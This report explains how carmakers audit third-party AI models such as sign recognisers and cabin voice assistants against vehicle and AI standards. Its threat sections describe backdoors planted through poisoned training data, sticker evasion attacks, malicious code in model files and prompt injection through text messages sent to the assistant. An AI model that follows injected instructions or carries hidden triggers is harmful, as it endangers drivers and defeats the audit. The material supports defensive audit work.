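# Security audits of third-party AI models in vehicles: standards and automated tools

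## Bought-in models in vehicles and what an audit of them decides

Carmakers buy many of the AI models in their vehicles from other firms. The camera system that reads speed-limit signs, the detector that finds lane markings and the assistant that answers spoken requests may each contain a model that the carmaker did not train. In a security audit of such a model, an auditor checks evidence against stated criteria and documents the work and the findings. The audit helps the carmaker decide whether to allow the model in the vehicle.

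An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The audit examines a *model component*, which is a trained model delivered as a part, with its weights, configuration and any code it needs to run. The *supplier* is the firm that delivers it, whether or not that firm trained it. The *integrator* is the carmaker or system supplier that builds it into a vehicle system.

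### Where the models sit

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) sorts the functions of an automated vehicle into layers. Localisation locates the vehicle on a map. Perception interprets the scene around it and predicts what other road users will do. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Another layer handles interaction with people, including voice interfaces and the cabin sensors that monitor the driver. AI plays a leading part in every layer except control, where its role is smaller.

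Cars with driver assistance, where a human stays in charge, already contain several of these functions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They found direct evidence that at least 13 of the brands use a windscreen camera to read traffic signs.

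Voice assistants have changed faster. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*, from January 2026, announced an assistant for the iX3 that uses Amazon's Alexa+ technology. It is built on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and composes its own replies. Drivers no longer need fixed commands, and the assistant can operate vehicle functions. In April, GM (2026) announced that Google's Gemini would come to its cars and that about 4 million vehicles in the United States were eligible. Gemini can summarise a driver's incoming messages and read them aloud, and GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, a notice for technicians, mentions changes to the climate control. GM's own assistant has more control over the vehicle. According to Dnistran's *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, it can control the dome lights, the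 electronic glove box and the charge port.

### Two running examples

Consider two bought-in components, both invented.

The sign recogniser comes from a small supplier. Its engineers download a vision model that a university group published, train it further on their own pictures of road signs, and sell the result to a carmaker for the driver-assistance computer. The component takes frames from the front camera and outputs each sign's type, position in the frame and confidence score. The car shows the current speed limit on the instrument display and passes it to the speed limiter.

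Other software processes the recogniser's output before it reaches that display. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. If the example car stores signs this way, a wrong output in a single frame is a different event from a wrong limit on the display, and an auditor has to know which of the two a test has measured.

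The cabin assistant comes from a larger supplier, which has bought a language model from an AI developer and added instructions and a list of vehicle functions. A small version of the model runs on the infotainment computer, and harder requests go to a bigger model on the supplier's servers. The assistant can set the temperature, lower the windows, start navigation, open the charge port and read out incoming messages. It has no connection to the steering or the brakes.

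### From public model to vehicle computer

The sign recogniser begins as a file on a public website such as Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on that site. Many are fine-tuned, meaning that an existing model was trained further on a more specific set of examples, and the study links them to their base models in family trees. Model cards, the summary sheets that accompany models, tend to get shorter further down the tree and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. An auditor who has only the fine-tuned model's card may therefore have less information than the base model's card offered.

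Next the supplier needs pictures of signs with correct labels, and it may buy both. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. Carmakers there depend heavily on suppliers, yet the interviewees struggled to specify what data and labels they needed. Inconsistent manual labelling was among the most serious problems. A carmaker that never specified the data has no standard for judging the supplier's dataset in an audit.

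The supplier then fine-tunes the model, packages it and delivers it. The integrator usually has to change it again so that it runs on the vehicle's chip, a step called conversion, for example by compiling it or storing the weights at lower numerical precision. After conversion, the file in the car differs from the delivered file, so an audit of the delivered file alone does not examine the model that the car runs.

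A flaw at the start of this path can reach the end. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and searched for them in public code. They found 3,757 of the models in use, in more than 5,000 code repositories, as well as 419 fine-tuned descendants. One flagged text classifier had over 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, some of which had inherited its unsafe file format. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted included a check of where a model had come from. These are open-source projects, so the figures do not give a rate for carmakers. The count of descendants relies on tags that name the base model, so it would miss any descendant whose supplier left the tag out.

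Buyers often cannot see this far back. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of participants in a British workshop had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The sample was small, with 18 survey responses from 13 organisations, and only some participants came from the car and transport industry.

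### What arrives in a delivery

A delivered model normally has several parts, and each can go wrong in its own way. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

| Part | What it is | Sign recogniser | Cabin assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | 25 million numbers | 3 billion numbers for the small model; none for the model on the servers |
| Computation graph | The calculations and their order | Image in, sign types and positions out | Text in, next piece of text out, over and over |
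| Configuration | Settings outside the weights | List of sign types, minimum confidence score | Standing instructions, list of functions the model may call |
| Pre- and post-processing code | Ordinary code around the model | Cropping of frames, removal of duplicate detections | Speech to text, conversion of replies into vehicle commands |
| Runtime library | Software that carries out the graph on the chip | The chip maker's library | An open-source library |

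In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a talk from the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz draws the boundary a little wider to include the mechanism that stores and loads the model and the interfaces that other software uses to reach it. The smaller parts deserve the same attention as the weights. If someone raised the sign recogniser's minimum confidence score from 0.6 to 0.95 (again illustrative), the recogniser could ignore many real signs even with its weights unchanged.

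### Why ordinary software testing falls short

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so a reviewer can read them and a tester can trace each one back to a requirement. A learned component, as Heyn and colleagues point out, infers its rules from data. The sign recogniser's rule that a red octagon means stop exists only as a pattern across millions of weights, which nobody can review the way they would review code.

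The remaining option is to feed the model inputs and check its outputs, but this kind of testing has severe limits. A requirement might be that small changes to an image must not alter the result, but Heyn and colleagues note that specifications often fail to define "small". Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish *benign accuracy*, the share of correct answers when nobody interferes, from *adversarial accuracy*, the share when an attacker interferes. Ordinary acceptance tests measure benign accuracy. Suppose the sign recogniser gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right, but someone has trained it to read any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. If no test image shows the sticker, the 99% score will not reveal the problem. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation even though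 its makers could steer it with inputs of their choosing.

The same paper gives three structural reasons why the usual software supply chain defences are insufficient for AI. The first is non-determinism. A buyer can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the result with the delivered file, but two training runs on the same data may produce different weights. The second is that a model can have several parent models, so a single version number is little help in tracing its origin. The third is behavioural coupling, which means that parts affect each other's behaviour. A new cropping routine could change what the sign recogniser detects, even if the routine contains no error.

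Conventional security testing still has its place. The runtime library and the processing code are ordinary software, with ordinary bugs.

### Four kinds of harm

An audit looks for malicious code in the delivery, planted behaviour, manipulation by inputs, and leakage.

An attacker can use a model file to deliver ordinary malicious code, which can do damage without any AI. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, explains the usual route. To move a model between computers, a developer packs it into a file, a step called serialisation. Some file formats can hold program code as well as the model's weights, and code that an attacker adds at this point can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Attackers can also put malicious code in installation scripts and pre-processing code. The first computer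 affected is often an engineer's at the supplier or the integrator, well before any car is involved.

Planted behaviour is part of the model itself. *Poisoning* means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The most worrying result is a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the yellow sticker above. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think crude poisoning is unlikely to reach production because it noticeably lowers the model's performance, whereas a backdoored model performs well until the trigger appears. An attacker can introduce a backdoor through the original training data, a ready-made public model or fine-tuning, and the sign recogniser is built using all three. In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no real incident of poisoning in automated vehicles.

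An attacker can manipulate a model through its inputs without tampering with the model itself. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input, such as a road sign, so that the model misreads it. A few stickers may be enough in a laboratory, though results on real cars have been much more mixed. The equivalent for the cabin assistant is *prompt injection*, in which the language model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as content. The assistant reads text messages, so a stranger could send one containing the words "open the charge port". According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, many engineers regard evasion as more of a performance problem than a security one. The distinction matters less for an audit than it seems, because the model misreads the sign either way, although an attacker can choose which sign.

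The Australian guidance describes leakage attacks that work out whether a certain record was in the training data or recover parts of that data from the model. Other attacks copy the model itself, by collecting its answers to many questions or by reading the data that flows between chips. Fernández Llorca and colleagues would make the audit for model theft optional, because they see a stolen model as the owner's commercial problem, but they want a thorough examination where users' privacy is at stake. On that view, the sign recogniser needs little auditing for leakage, while the cabin assistant needs a good deal because it handles voices and private messages.

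### Audit, test, certification and type approval

A test applies a procedure and records the result. For example, it might show a recogniser 500 stop signs with stickers and count how many the recogniser misses. An audit uses tests as one source of evidence. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose that an audit validate the model's design, test its robustness within the system and test whether its defences are sound. Much of the work of validating the design is reading and questioning, because even a perfect test score does not show which data the supplier used or why it chose one defence over another.

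In certification, an independent body formally states that a product meets a published standard. Integrators would like to rely on certificates for model components, but the groundwork for certifying them is incomplete. Wallace Ruiz argues that SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices, could cover AI components, but that it lacks, among other things, a catalogue of attack methods and AI-specific requirements on retraining and adversarial testing.

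Type approval is an authority's permission to sell a vehicle type, granted once the maker has shown that the type meets the rules. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe older vehicle rules as prescribing a test with a few fixed conditions. Newer rules for assisted and automated driving set requirements across a range of conditions, and authorities may retest cars already in production. Consumer programmes such as Euro NCAP buy approved cars and compare their performance. A car with a backdoor in its sign recogniser can pass all these tests if the trigger never appears on a test track.

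### The decision

The auditor reports findings and the integrator decides. It can accept the component, accept it with conditions, or reject it.

Plain acceptance means the evidence meets every criterion. Conditional acceptance suits a problem that somebody can fix or contain. If the sign recogniser arrives in a file format that can carry code, the supplier can redeliver it in a format that holds only numbers. If the cabin assistant acts on instructions in text messages, the integrator can block vehicle commands while the assistant reads messages aloud, and then test the block. Each condition needs a person responsible and a check before the car goes on sale, because otherwise the car could be sold with the problem unresolved.

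An integrator can reject a model without proof of an attack. If the small supplier cannot say which public model it started from, and nobody can find out, the auditor has no evidence of a backdoor but cannot rule out that the supplier started from a known bad model. Whether that uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the component does. An integrator might accept the recogniser for a car that only displays the speed limit, but reject the same model for a car that brakes automatically based on its output.

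## What existing vehicle and AI rules already require

No law sets out criteria for auditing a model component. Vehicle law makes cyber security a condition of sale but contains almost nothing about learned models. AI standards list the relevant attacks but are mostly voluntary. An auditor can take criteria from both, as long as the audit report distinguishes legal requirements from those that bind the supplier only through its contract with the integrator.

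### Regulation 155: cyber security as a condition of sale

UN Regulation No. 155 has the most force. It comes from a forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) where governments agree on common vehicle rules. Countries that apply a rule grant type approval under it. The European Union has required approval under Regulation 155 for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes the amendments up to January 2025, and working groups were discussing further amendments in May 2026.

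The regulation sets requirements for the carmaker at two levels, the company and the vehicle type. The company needs a certificate for its *cybersecurity management system*, the processes it uses to handle cyber risk over a vehicle's life, and must renew it at least every three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The carmaker submits a risk assessment and its test results, and the authority tests a vehicle to check whether the documented protections are present. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate application forms and report templates for the two levels. A model component matters at both, because the company audit covers how the integrator vets its suppliers and the vehicle assessment covers the sign recogniser in a particular car.

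Suppliers have few duties of their own under UNECE's text. The carmaker must collect and verify information through the supply chain, manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type, and show how its management system handles its dependence on contractors. One clause requires the carmaker or supplier to give the approval authority enough information for its checks, even when that information is confidential know-how, which the authority must keep confidential. If the authority does not get enough information to assess the vehicle's cyber security, it must refuse approval. An integrator's own auditor has no such power and must secure access through the purchase contract.

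Every risk assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex, along with any other relevant risk. The annex never mentions AI or machine learning, so an auditor has to fit the harms a model can cause into entries about other threats.

The annex clearly covers malicious code in a model file, because it lists malware and software manipulated before an update. It also covers model backdoors reasonably well. One entry is for hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which describes a sign recogniser with a planted trigger. But the matching countermeasure is to follow cybersecurity best practices for software and hardware development, which doesn't tell an auditor what to check in a model with 25 million weights. The annex uses the word "backdoors" only for ways into a server.

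Evasion attacks do not fit any entry well. The closest is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. When a sticker on a stop sign causes an error, the camera has still captured the sign accurately, and the error occurs in the model.

The annex also doesn't fully address prompt injection. It warns against accepting information from an untrusted source, and its remedy is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. The stranger's text message about the charge port can pass both checks, since it came from that phone and nobody altered it. An integrator could apply the remedy and still have a cabin assistant that follows instructions from strangers.

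### Regulation 156: which software is in the car

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates and the processes a carmaker uses to manage them. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an unofficial English copy of the original version, defines software as the part of an electronic control system "that consists of digital data and instruction". A model's weights are digital data, so replacing them is a software update even if no code changes. A software update can also include changes to configuration parameters, which would cover raising the sign recogniser's minimum confidence score.

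The carmaker assigns an identification number to software that matters to a type approval and keeps a register of its versions, with data for checking their integrity. These data can be *hashes*, short values computed from a file that change if the file changes. The carmaker must have a process for confirming that the versions on a component match the register. It must also assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle after an update. This is the closest vehicle law comes to requiring a check of whether one model's audit still holds for its replacement.

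A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was harmless to begin with. A model that already contained a backdoor would still pass the check.

The register covers software that is relevant to a type approval, so it may not include the cabin assistant, although the carmaker must still document the purpose and effects of every update for the vehicle type. On a plain reading, the larger language model on the supplier's servers is not part of an electronic control system in the car, so the supplier could replace it overnight without making a software update under Regulation 156. Regulation 155 covers attacks through back-end servers, but an ordinary change of model is not an attack. An integrator that wants notice of such changes should ask for it in the contract.

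UNECE's forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to UN R156 in November 2025. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UN R156*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A later working paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, interprets the amendments as requiring an identification number for every type approval that the carmaker assesses during an update to cars already on the road, except for systems it does not plan to update. That would make it easier to trace which approval a new sign recogniser affects, but would add no test of the recogniser itself.

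### The ISO documents

The UN regulations set goals and leave most of the engineering to standards. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance last updated in May 2026 by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, maps Regulation 155 closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and names ISO 24089 as the nearest standard for Regulation 156. Neither standard is law, but they bind a supplier when a customer puts them in a contract, which is common in the car industry.

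ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Its method for rating threats is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Its most useful tool for bought-in parts is the *cybersecurity interface agreement*, in which customer and supplier record who does which security work, what information they will share, and when support ends. Before making this agreement, the customer evaluates whether the supplier can do the work.

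The standard has no provisions specific to learned models, but the two sides can add their own to an interface agreement. For the sign recogniser, the agreement could state who tests for backdoors, who keeps the training records and who pays for retraining if the public base model turns out to be flawed after the car is on sale. If the agreement doesn't mention backdoor tests, each side may assume that the other ran them.

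ISO/SAE 21434 also has a rule for off-the-shelf components, which are not developed for a particular customer. The integrator must gather the security documentation and judge whether the component suits its intended use and whether the documentation can support the remaining security work. If the documentation is inadequate, the integrator has to do the missing work itself. The public model underneath the sign recogniser is a fair example. The missing work could be substantial, since a short model card may be the only documentation.

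ISO/PAS 5112 (2022) explains how to audit an organisation's cybersecurity engineering. It adapts general guidance on auditing management systems to the car industry, and covers the audit programme, the auditors' competence and the evidence they should look for. It includes a questionnaire based on ISO/SAE 21434. An auditor of AI models can reuse much of this procedure, but it is designed to assess a company and its processes, so a supplier could pass while shipping a backdoored model.

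ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the vehicle industry's existing safety standards to AI. It covers safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring after release. It mainly addresses harm from errors and inadequate performance rather than from attackers, but it is still useful to a security auditor because it calls for records of where data came from and how the developer checked it. An auditor needs much the same records to look for signs of data poisoning, and a supplier that already follows ISO/PAS 8800 should be able to produce them without extra work.

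### China's mandatory standard

In China, GB 44495-2024 is mandatory. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and from January 2028 it will also apply to types already approved. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system that deals with dependence on suppliers. It adds technical requirements and test methods, absent from Regulation 155, for external connections, communications, software updates and data. Two laboratories using those methods should run roughly the same tests, a consistency that model audits lack. However, none of the methods is designed to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

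In September 2026, China added a standard on vehicle software quality and defects. Defects and sabotage only partly overlap, so a search for defects could easily miss a backdoor.

### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

The most detailed criteria for models come from outside the car industry. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. Publication does not make it compulsory, and the Estonian edition (EVS, 2025) lists no directive or regulation alongside it.

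The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It assigns duties by role, and the two most relevant roles here are the *developer*, which creates or adapts a model, and the *system operator*, which embeds a model in its own systems or maintains it. In the running examples, the suppliers are developers and the integrator is a system operator. An integrator that converts the sign recogniser for the vehicle's chip has arguably adapted it, and would then also have a developer's duties.

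ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An auditor has to make the same distinction, because some of the provisions that look strongest are only recommendations.

The standard requires anyone who uses an external component to carry out a security risk assessment and due diligence that cover AI-specific risks. Anyone who works with an external provider must also do due diligence on the provider, and should make sure that it follows the standard. A system operator may still choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. The standard gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. The operator must also share this documentation with end-users in an accessible form. Read literally, this would require a carmaker to tell drivers that the origin of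 its sign-recognition model is unclear, which few carmakers seem likely to do.

The standard requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. This is one of its most useful provisions for an integrator, because it rules out relying on the supplier's test report alone. But it does not specify which evaluations to re-run, or whether to run them before or after conversion, so an integrator could repeat the supplier's accuracy test on the delivered file and claim to have complied.

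Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for model components that they give to others, so that recipients can verify them. They must also document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. People tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and the record at least lets the supplier check whether its model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

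The standard requires developers to put every released model through a security assessment and system operators to test before deployment. It only recommends that both use independent testers with skills relevant to their AI systems. A supplier can therefore test its own model without breaching the standard, so an integrator that wants outside testers has to make them a condition of purchase.

Other provisions are relevant to the cabin assistant. An AI system shall have only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, which raises the question of whether the assistant needs access to the charge port. Developers should also check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system.

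The standard also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify which attacks a tester should try, how many times to try them, or what *attack success rate* would be too high. This rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong behaviour the attacker wants. A supplier could therefore state compliance for a sign recogniser that fails in 2% of sticker attacks or for one that fails in 40% (both figures are illustrative).

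A companion document, TS 104 216, may narrow this gap. ETSI describes it as guidance for evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, reported in January 2026 that the guidance was still in development, so an auditor should check ETSI's publications list before treating it as a finished test method.

### Why two European laws largely pass cars by

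Of the laws covered here, the EU AI Act comes closest to describing what a model audit should look for. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The sign recogniser is exposed to the first three, and the cabin assistant to all four.

But the article does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, mainly its rule for classifying systems, its amendments to other laws and a review clause. The amendments require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain later vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15's requirements may therefore eventually apply to cars through vehicle law.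 Because the high-risk duties do not apply directly to these vehicles, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone those duties makes little difference to carmakers.

The exclusion covers only high-risk systems, and the cabin assistant probably isn't one. The Act's lighter duties can therefore apply, such as making sure people know they are talking to an AI. Since August 2025, the developer of the underlying language model has also had its own duties, including supplying documentation to companies that build the model into their products. Models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from this requirement. The assistant's supplier can ask for the documentation, and the auditor should ask to see it.

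The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. The Act requires due diligence on third-party components and a list of the software in a product, both of which would help an auditor. However, it excludes products that fall under the EU's general safety regulation for vehicles, which extends to systems and components designed for cars, so both running examples appear to be excluded. The Act may well cover a runtime library that its maker also sells for doorbells and cameras, so an auditor may find better documentation for the library than for the model it runs.

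### The American rule on origin

The US connected-vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, bars certain software from passenger vehicles if its developer or supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a separate ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply and keep evidence of their checks.

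The rule covers software that directly enables a vehicle's radio communications and software for automated driving systems, which can perform the whole driving task. The sign recogniser supports a human driver, so it falls outside the second category. The cabin assistant probably falls outside both, unless part of it runs the car's data connection.

If the supplier sold the same recogniser for a self-driving system, the origin of its base model would matter. The rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose full human-readable source code is available. The exemption lapses if somebody modifies the software for proprietary purposes and does not share the result. A supplier that downloads a Chinese university's vision model, trains it further and sells the result privately has done roughly that. The rule does not specifically address model weights, so lawyers could dispute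 whether they count as software. The rule also exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company with the barred links works on it afterwards.

The rule gives security auditors a reason to trace a model's origins, but little else. It restricts models by supplier, whether or not they are compromised, so a model with a backdoor can still pass if its supplier is permitted.

### Do general duties already cover models?

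On one reading, these rules need no special provisions for AI models. A carmaker must assess every relevant risk, whatever the technology, and that already includes a backdoor in a sign recogniser. Abate (2021) similarly argued that type-approval testing already addresses some AI risks, including unauthorised access and manipulation. Broad duties also still apply when new kinds of attack appear. A 2020 regulation that listed the evasion attacks known at the time would not have mentioned a voice assistant that follows instructions in text messages.

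The latest UN rule on automated driving takes the same approach. It relies more on the company's safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. UNECE's forum approved the rule in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, but it is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object before it counts as adopted, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), and the UN received the draft only on 28 July. The rule would not apply to either running example, because neither is an automated driving system.

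On the other reading, a duty without criteria is hard to audit. According to a proposal for a UN working group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, carmakers were presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the carmakers had developed it. An authority can demand evidence about a backdoor risk under Regulation 155, but it has no criteria for deciding whether 50 test images are enough or whether 50,000 are needed.

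The two readings are compatible. The legal duty exists, and a carmaker could not excuse a backdoored recogniser by pointing out that Regulation 155 never mentions AI. But there is no agreed way to tell whether the carmaker has done enough, so two competent authorities can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Proposals from 2026 would fill the gap in different ways. In October the Netherlands suggested an AI management system alongside the existing ones for cyber security and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, the system would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring through company processes, without AI-specific product tests or fresh approval for each model update. That would give auditors better records to examine but would not settle the 50-or-50,000 question. Skipping fresh approval also looks risky, because new weights can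 introduce a new backdoor.

Britain has proposed approving components separately under Regulation 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a subgroup began work on the idea in spring 2026. This would let a supplier have a part assessed once for many carmakers. However, the draft concerns electrical and electronic sub-assemblies, and it is unclear whether a file of model weights would count as one. A related British paper on automated driving systems, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that separate approval could lead suppliers to withhold information and leave legal responsibility unclear, problems that also arise in audits of third-party models.

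Regulation 155 also contains a quicker route that needs no amendment. It requires authorities to tell each other which methods, criteria and minimum performance levels they use. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. One authority could start that process by publishing a minimum backdoor test for bought-in models.

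### Where the rules stop

The table compares the checks in a model audit with the nearest rules. A check counts as specific if two auditors applying the rule independently would do roughly the same thing and could compare results. R155 and R156 are the two UN regulations.

| Check | Nearest vehicle rule | ETSI standard (voluntary) | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the supplier | R155: manage supplier-related risks | Due diligence on provider and component | Partly; the questions to ask are open |
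| Trace the base model | R155: collect and verify supply-chain information | Written justification if documentation is poor | Partly; no rule on how far back to go |
| Trace the training data | ISO/PAS 8800: dataset records, for safety | Source and use of public data | Partly; no way to show that records are complete |
| Confirm the delivered file is the right one | R156: version register with integrity data | Developer publishes hashes | Yes |
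| Find malicious code in the model file | R155: malware as a listed threat | Security assessment before release | Partly; no list of unsafe file formats |
| Find backdoors | R155: compromised parts, in general terms | Poisoning as part of threat modelling | No; no method, number of tests or pass mark |
| Test against altered signs | R155: any other relevant risk | Withstand adversarial attacks | No; no set of attacks or maximum success rate |
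| Test the assistant for prompt injection | R155: untrusted sources of information | Minimum permissions, check for unintended influence | No; no test messages or pass mark |
| Test for leakage of training data | R155: unauthorised access to personal data | Check outputs for reverse engineering | No; no measure of acceptable leakage |
| Compare the converted model with the audited one | R156: identify the installed version | Re-run evaluations | No; no reference inputs or permitted difference |
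| Repeat the audit after an update | R156: assess whether test results still apply | New security tests after major updates, as a recommendation | Partly; no definition of a major change to weights |
| Use independent testers | R155: the authority tests a vehicle, by sampling | Recommended | Partly; no test of a tester's skill with models |

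## Setting the scope, depth and access of the audit

No law or standard fixes how many altered signs or hostile text messages an auditor should try, so the auditor has to decide. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method in ISO/SAE 21434, is a defensible way to do so. Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle, but a smaller TARA for the model component can separate the threats that deserve weeks of testing from those that need only a paragraph of explanation.

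### Rating the threats to both components

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains how to attack chips and debug ports step by step, and most of its advice also applies to AI models.

For the sign recogniser, the *asset*, or thing worth protecting, is the speed limit it reports, and the property to protect is that limit's integrity. In the *damage scenario*, which describes the harm to people, the recogniser reports a limit of 30 km/h on a motorway, the speed limiter cuts the engine's power, and a following car runs into the back. In the *threat scenario*, the auditor names the property that fails (the reported limit no longer matches the sign) but not the technique. The technique belongs in the *attack path*, the steps from the attacker's starting point to the failure. The recogniser has at least two attack paths: somebody can design a sticker pattern and put it on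 a motorway sign, or somebody at the firm that labels the supplier's training pictures can add poisoned ones.

The auditor then rates the *impact* as negligible, moderate, major or severe for each of safety, finances, operation and privacy. The motorway collision might be rated major for safety, while the same misreading might be moderate in a car that only displays the limit.

For the cabin assistant, one asset is the set of commands it sends to the vehicle. In one damage scenario, the windows drop at motorway speed and the noise distracts the driver. The impact might be moderate. The threat scenario is a command the driver never gave. In the attack path, a stranger finds the driver's number, texts an instruction, and waits for the driver to ask for new messages.

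Risks to the assistant can also come from elsewhere in the vehicle or from outside it. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that outside apps, websites and cloud services account for more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) traces how a small distortion in another part of the vehicle, such as perception, can grow into unsafe behaviour by an AI agent. The auditor should therefore set the scope by tracing where data flows, and include the supplier's servers.

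ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies choose how to rate the *feasibility* of an attack. Its most detailed example method adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
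| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Feasibility and impact together determine a *risk value* from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the standard's example matrix, in which high feasibility with the worst impact gives 5, and medium feasibility with major impact gives 3.

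All the scores in the next table are illustrative.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | Major | 1 |
| Altered sign, follower | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | Major | 4 |
| Backdoor through bought pictures | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium | Major | 3 |
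| Instruction in a text message | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High | Moderate | 3 |

The first two rows describe the same sticker, used by different attackers. The first attacker buys a driver-assistance computer from a scrapyard and spends months finding a pattern that works. A follower downloads the pattern and prints it. Breier and Hou recommend basing the rating on the follower, because cars stay in service for well over a decade and attack instructions spread in that time. They also don't count a component as resistant to an attack without evidence. The sticker therefore keeps its rating of 4 until test results justify a lower one. A threat scenario takes the rating of its most feasible path, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains, so the threat to the reported limit is rated 4 overall.

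These totals look more exact than they are. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort directly. They poisoned half the training pictures of a small road-sign classifier, using a free toolkit and a gaming graphics card. Training and attack together took about 17 minutes, and accuracy fell from 94% with the original dataset to 6% with the poisoned one. They counted 21 steps, recorded the time and the hardware load, and found no sound way to merge the three into one number. Their experiment leaves out getting control of the pictures, which is probably the hardest part for a real attacker. An auditor should report the five scores next to the total, so that a reader can see which assumption affects it most.

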